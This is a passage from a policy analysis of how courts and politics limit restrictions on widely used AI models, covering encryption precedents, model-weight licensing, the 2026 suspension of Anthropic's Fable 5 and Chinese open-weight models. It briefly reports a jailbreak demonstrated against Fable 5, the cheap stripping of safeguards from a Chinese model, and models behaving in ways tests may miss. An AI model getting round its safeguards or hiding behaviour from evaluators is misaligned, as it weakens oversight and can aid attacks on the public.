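Bernstein's victory set no binding precedent, although lawyers still cite the opinion's reasoning. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before any rehearing, and the case went back to the district court. A judge there dismissed what remained in 2003 because the government was not threatening to enforce the rules against Bernstein.

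Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. He lost in the district court, which thought source code was mainly functional. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code. It accepted that national security could justify restricting code for what it does, but said the government must show that the harm is real and that the restriction would directly reduce it. In terms of the inequality, the government needs evidence for p × L and for e. The court sent the case back because the rules had changed, and never decided whether the old ones were valid.

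*Junger* is still good law in four states, but it concerns source code, which people write and read, and people don't read model weights to learn what the developer thinks. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

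Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a chatbot's answer is hard to see as a message from one person to another, since it may favor Paul over the other Beatles when neither the user nor anyone at the company does. Another Lawfare essay argues that a language model has a claim to the strongest protection because it is a model of expression itself. The first view seems more likely to prevail for the weights file, since both academics relied on communication between programmers, but neither essay claims that the question is settled.

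### Licences and prior restraint

A prior restraint prevents someone from speaking, instead of punishing them afterwards. A requirement to get a licence before publishing is one kind, and American courts are especially suspicious of it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required three safeguards:

- the censor must decide within a short, fixed time;
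- a court must be able to review the decision quickly;
- the censor must go to court to justify a ban, and must prove that the film is unprotected.

The Ninth Circuit panel found that the encryption rules lacked such safeguards. Officials had deadlines for most applications, but not for those they referred to the president, and applicants could not ask a court to review a refusal.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, leaves open whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible because a court that later decides weights are speech could strike down a licensing system without deadlines or judicial review just when the government needs it. Even if the court decides otherwise, the government will have lost only a little speed and some freedom to refuse licences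 without explanation.

A system that followed *Freedman* closely might give officials 30 days to test a model before publication. To block publication, they would have to ask a judge and present evidence of the danger. If they did nothing, the developer could publish on the 31st day. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, has called for some similar limits on government power to restrict a model, including disclosure and judicial review. Its proposal would also let Congress overrule a restriction.

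The main difficulty is the deadline, because a film censor can watch a film in two hours, but testers may need months to find out whether a model helps with a pathogen. A longer deadline would make the tests more useful but the system harder to defend in court. A judge may also have to rely on evidence too dangerous to publish.

### Tailoring a rule to a general tool

Safeguards like these make a licensing system fairer, but it may still cover too much. If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts normally apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to choose the least restrictive way of achieving a compelling aim. If the law has another purpose and affects speech only incidentally, they apply intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Lawyers call both requirements narrow tailoring, though the second is much easier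 to meet.

Either requirement is harder to meet when a tool has many lawful uses. Suppose a law requires a licence to publish any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and only 5 of the 100 models it covers have dangerous abilities. The law then burdens the developers and users of 95 harmless models. A law that covers only models that do well on a test of dangerous abilities would burden far fewer people, if the test is accurate.

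A narrower law that restricts models based on what they can output about viruses could still face stricter scrutiny than a limit on training computation, because it arguably regulates content and judges may see the computation limit as content-neutral. A government might therefore choose the cruder computation limit because it is easier to defend in court.

Even a dangerous model has many lawful uses, so its developer will argue that the government could have required it to filter the training data instead of banning the weights. Courts also consider whether people have other ways to communicate, so hosted access, if available, helps the government's case. The substitutes that determine v therefore also affect whether a restriction is lawful.

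The First Amendment may limit restrictions on weights even if weights aren't speech, because people use models to write and to find information. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on paper and ink, which aren't speech, because the tax singled out newspapers. A law aimed at a tool for writing might raise a similar problem. But if a court sees a restriction on weights as ordinary product regulation, the government only needs a rational reason for it, and the number of lawful users will hardly matter.

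The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital-rights group, told the Commerce Department that open models have a wide variety of benefits and that the government might need to tailor its interventions to satisfy the First Amendment.

### Proportionality and open models in Europe

European Union law's general test of proportionality resembles the inequality more closely than any of the American tests do. A measure must be suitable for achieving a legitimate aim, so e can't be zero. It must be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work as well. And its burdens must not be out of proportion to its benefits, so a court can consider N × v directly.

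In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice used this test to strike down a law that required telephone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications. One reason was that the law affected almost the whole European population, including people with no connection to serious crime. But in 2020 the same court ruled that governments facing a serious threat to national security may order companies to keep such records for all customers for a limited time.

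The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts some open models from part of its rules. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. This requirement doesn't apply if they publish the weights and other details under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, but they must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

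This exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American rule on closed weights. The largest Llama 3.1 model exceeds the Act's threshold, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest released Chinese models do too. A developer above the threshold must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but may still publish the weights.

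Wide use would help a developer argue that a restriction is disproportionate, but under the EU AI Act it can also be a reason for stricter rules. Regulators may classify a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the computation limit, and its reach is one of the factors they consider. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market when it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

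### Security and scale

In September 2020 a judge in San Francisco blocked a federal ban on the messaging app WeChat because she thought it might well burden far more speech than necessary. Many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app, and the government had given little consideration to narrower measures, such as keeping it off officials' phones.

In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. TikTok had about 170 million American users, several times as many as WeChat. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny, but gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about national security. The size of the audience helped the government's case, because China might have obtained data about all those people. It also helped that Congress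 had passed the law and that the app could continue under another owner.

Courts have also upheld restrictions on code that has lawful uses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. Some people wanted the program to play their own DVDs on Linux computers. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and still found the order narrow enough, even though copies of the program were already circulating online.

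Outside the law of speech, governments routinely license products that almost everyone uses. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* suggests three American systems as templates for AI: certification of aircraft designs, staged approval of medicines and rules to prevent nuclear accidents. Airliners and antibiotics have a vast number of lawful users, but a manufacturer can't sell either just by showing that most people will use it lawfully. These systems survive partly because the manufacturer has to get the approval, and its customers can then use the product. A licence for publishing weights could work the same way if officials approved most models quickly. If they refused most of them, developers could argue much more strongly that the system was a ban.

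## Who opposes and who supports restrictions on a widely used technology

A restriction that courts would uphold can still fail if too many powerful people object to it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a few people who each lose a lot usually organise better than many people who each lose a little. Suppose a restriction costs ten million users $100 a year each and 20 companies $50 million a year each. Each group loses $1 billion a year. Most of the users won't write to their representative, since $100 isn't worth much trouble and one more letter makes no difference. Any of the companies would pay for a lobbyist.

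Wide use of a technology creates opposition to restrictions mainly through companies. Firms that make the technology, sell the hardware for it or build it into other products each have enough at stake to object. A missile designer has less reason to object, because its main customer is the government that wants the secrecy.

The people a restriction protects are harder to organise. Someone who escaped a theft because the thief couldn't get hold of a model will never know it. Police and intelligence agencies argue on behalf of such people, but they also want easier surveillance. An attack can change the politics because its victims can be named, but it doesn't always. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for a ban on encryption that governments couldn't read, but he gave up the idea about a month later.

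### The campaign against the encryption controls

Software companies were among the first organised opponents of the encryption controls. In November 1993 Maria Cantwell, a congresswoman whose district included Microsoft's headquarters, introduced a bill to exempt most mass-market encryption software. She dropped it the following July, after Vice President Al Gore promised that the administration would study what the controls cost exporters.

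Civil-liberties groups fought restrictions on encryption partly in court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation sponsored Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit, and the Ohio branch of the American Civil Liberties Union represented Peter Junger. Banks wanted strong encryption for payments, but the government kept making exceptions for them. Such exceptions make a restriction easier to maintain because they give the most powerful users less reason to demand a general repeal.

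Bob Goodlatte, a Republican from Virginia, led the repeal effort in the House with a bill called the SAFE Act. Five committees produced contradictory versions of the 1997 bill. The Intelligence Committee added the domestic controls that the FBI wanted, while the Commerce Committee voted down a similar amendment by 35 to 16. The full House did not vote on any of the versions. The FBI and the NSA had fewer allies than the software industry did, but they could still block a repeal through the committees that oversaw them.

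In 1998, more than 100 companies joined trade associations and advocacy groups in Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that later helped pay for the count of foreign encryption products. By 1999, 258 of the 435 House members had co-sponsored Goodlatte's latest bill. Senator John McCain, who had sponsored a key-recovery bill two years earlier, now proposed relaxing the controls.

On 16 September 1999 the administration announced that it would drop most of the limits, and the new rules followed in January. The administration also asked Congress for $80 million over four years for an FBI centre to help investigators deal with encrypted evidence, which made the change easier for the police to accept.

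Lobbying alone doesn't explain the repeal well, and it probably affected when the repeal happened more than whether it did. The same industry had lobbied for six years and mostly lost. In the meantime, foreign products had multiplied, a non-profit had broken DES, and an appeals panel had ruled for Bernstein. Gore was also running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley.

### The order against Anthropic

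In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models that were already in wide use, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both are closed models, so the order applied to hosted access rather than published weights. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5 but more safeguards, and Anthropic sells it to the general public.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled the models for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

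The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. Press reports named the partner as Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Sacks said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

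In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It said the flaws found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The company argued that if this justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, nobody could release a new one.

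Nobody has published the demonstration, so outsiders can't judge who was right. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking capabilities. That counts against the official explanation, as does the fact that the Defense Department had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year over how the military could use its models.

### Whether hosted access is an export

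The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, officials cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order nevertheless applied to foreigners from every country.

To apply the export rules to foreigners inside the country, the department had to treat a conversation with a model as a release of the model. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this "a considerable stretch", for three main reasons:

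- The user receives an answer and never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.
- The rule on foreigners inside the country leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

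The government's best reply is that someone who asks a hosted model enough questions can copy part of its ability without access to the weights, by training another model on the answers (distillation). Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that an answer may itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop something on the control list. That would justify blocking certain answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters didn't work.

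In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. This suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. The narrow reading of that law seems the better one as applied to customers, though Anthropic's foreign employees who handled the weights probably fell within the rules.

Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. The order's weak legal basis had made little practical difference because Anthropic obeyed at once. Officials can shut down a hosted model by sending one letter to one company, even on doubtful authority, but they have no similar way to remove a file from thousands of private drives.

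### Why the order lasted 18 days

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that neither model still needed a licence, and access began to return the next day.

In return, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release and to set up teams to research the government's concerns. It also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The administration had given up the blanket ban, but it still wanted to decide who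 gets a powerful model first.

Foreign reaction gave the Trump administration a reason to settle quickly. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, called the shutdown "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, counts about 46 countries that were already funding about 135 AI projects of their own. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance drove foreign customers away from American technology companies. He recalls that the White House at first discussed only national security and took weeks to notice the commercial damage.

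The case fits Olson's argument only loosely, because there was one organised loser and its rivals stood to gain customers while its models were offline. Still, a recall is unusually visible because people lose a tool they were already using. If a government stops a developer from publishing new weights, users lose something they have never had, so far fewer will complain.

### Kimi K3 and the accusation of copying

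Chinese open-weight models raised a different problem, because American officials could restrict only the people who used them. The administration had considered this repeatedly in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four plans:

- adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans can't export to without a licence;
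- issuing an official warning about the laboratories;
- making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches;
- using powers over domestic supply chains against the models.

Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all four. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms in June 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

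Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable American models. Within a week, Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying American models by distillation. According to Axios's *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), he called ordinary distillation vital to open innovation and objected only to covert, industrial-scale copying. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

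The accusation that Chinese developers had copied American laboratories' work helped the administration politically, because those laboratories have lobbyists and the possible victims of a future hacking attack do not. It also let officials threaten Chinese developers without attacking open weights in general, which American businesses were using more and more.

It is uncertain how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. Uren reports that Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, didn't think distillation could explain the model's performance, although OpenAI would benefit if people believed that it did. SiliconANGLE found no evidence that Moonshot had trained the model on Mythos.

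A listing might also achieve less than its supporters hope. Axios reports that it would effectively cut off American access without a licence. But Hugging Face still ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 model in July 2026, even though Z.AI (which the House committees call Zhipu) had been on the Entity List since January 2025. The list restricts what Americans send to a company, and people who download published weights send it almost nothing. Treasury sanctions could go further, though the exemption for informational materials might protect downloads.

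### The July letter

On 24 July technology companies published an open letter on open weights, which Microsoft hosts. It had 77 signatories in its first days, according to PPC Land, and more than 250 by August. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to deal with unlawful copying through narrower rules. They accepted that nobody can take weights back after a release, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in an open model.

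Most signatories had a commercial reason to agree.

| Signatories | Examples | What a restriction could cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | Sales of hardware to people who run their own models |
| Hosting companies | CoreWeave, Together AI, Fireworks AI | Products that they didn't have to train |
| Businesses that use AI | DoorDash, Uber, Pinterest | Cheaper models and the freedom to modify them |
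| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | The value of start-ups that build on open models |
| Developers of closed models | Google, OpenAI | Some openness of their own, since both also publish smaller models |

The letter names hospitals, farms and classrooms among the beneficiaries of open weights, but almost all the signatories are technology companies or their investors, as Olson would have predicted. This makes the coalition narrower than that of the 1990s, in which civil-liberties groups played a large part.

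An anonymous source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months. Axios doesn't name the laboratories.

### Dario Amodei's position

Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in an Anthropic post on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

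He most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that only the Chinese army ever sees. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may increase that risk, but that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

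Amodei supports three other measures: ending sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He admits the tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons.

He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control, but he did not agree that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Someone with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well.

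His argument against a ban on business use is convincing, and it goes against his company's interest, since he concedes that a ban would shield American developers from competition. But his alternatives would still burden his rivals. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow the Chinese companies that undercut Anthropic's prices, and a testing requirement could delay or prevent the release of an open model. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a similar system that would require any model to pass safety tests before being sold in the United States.

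### The case for restricting Chinese models

The strongest argument for restriction is that the public bears a risk that companies choosing cheap models don't have to take into account. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so if a closed model gains a dangerous hacking skill in January, anyone may be able to download a similar one between May and August. Uren notes that the institute was testing Chinese models from mid-April and that Kimi K3 seemed a significant advance on them. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China add that removing the safeguards from Z.AI's newest model costs only a few thousand dollars in computing.

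The committees cite that autumn's breaches at South Korean banks as an early warning. The attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model, and the victims were large institutions whose customers and regulators could demand action. But the evidence is second-hand, and the committees' foreword doesn't show that the attack would have failed with a different model. An American ban on business use wouldn't have stopped it either. The breaches support limits on what developers release, but the United States can impose those on a Chinese company only indirectly, for example by denying it chips.

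Restricting use makes more sense against risks to the users themselves. The committees found that Chinese models can behave in ways that ordinary tests may not detect, which would be serious in a power station. They also warn of dependence on suppliers that answer to Beijing. A downloaded model would keep working if relations broke down, but its users could lose access to the next version, which China's draft export rules would allow Beijing to withhold.

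### The November recommendations and what has passed

The two committees published their report on 20 November with 12 recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they want the government to:

- prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and in work on federal contracts;
- remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
- stop anyone from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants.

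They also propose a national programme for American open-weight models. Mint reports that the programme would combine public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training.

These recommendations would restrict Chinese models where the government is the customer or where a failure would be most dangerous. Airbnb could still run its customer service on Qwen, and most of the companies behind the July letter would be left alone, which keeps N small in the inequality.

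By early December the United States had done much less than Bessent had threatened. An order made public in October barred DeepSeek from the systems of civilian federal agencies. On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List, including a Singapore unit of Alibaba, but it did so because they might divert advanced chips, as Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. The White House had also drawn up a framework for cooperating with developers before they release models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework's text rules out any reading that would restrict open models already released.

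Congress advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). No law against private use of Chinese weights appears to have passed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to tighten chip controls through the annual defence bill. The Democrats won both houses in November, so the committees that wrote the recommendations will have new chairmen in January.

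### Breadth, foreign competition or lobbying

Wide use alone can't explain these outcomes. Congress voted to force the sale of TikTok despite its huge American audience, and the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5 even though it was popular. Lobbying alone isn't enough either, as the software industry's first six years showed.

Advanced chips help to separate the explanations. They have many uses, and Nvidia is one of the most powerful lobbyists in Washington, yet the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. After months of lobbying, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, won permission in December 2025 to sell one model, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, according to Lau and colleagues, and Congress was discussing a permanent ban on the most advanced ones. The main difference from encryption is that Chinese buyers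 couldn't get equally good chips elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because American buyers can still get the chips, whereas the encryption rules weakened products at home too.

Foreign competition therefore seems to best explain why the encryption controls ended. It also explains much of the hesitation over Chinese weights, since an American rule can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model and would deprive American businesses of a product that no domestic developer yet offers at the same price. Breadth of use probably explains why the proposals stop at government systems and critical infrastructure, but it fits the June reversal less well, because Anthropic also had to make concessions and nobody outside the government knows how much the foreign reaction mattered.

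The American open-weight programme could change these politics. If it produced a model as good and as cheap as Kimi K3, DoorDash would have a substitute, Nvidia would sell the same chips to run it, and the American developer would gain from a ban on its Chinese rivals. Much of the July coalition would then have little reason to oppose a ban, even though the ban would be no better at stopping a criminal with a downloaded copy.
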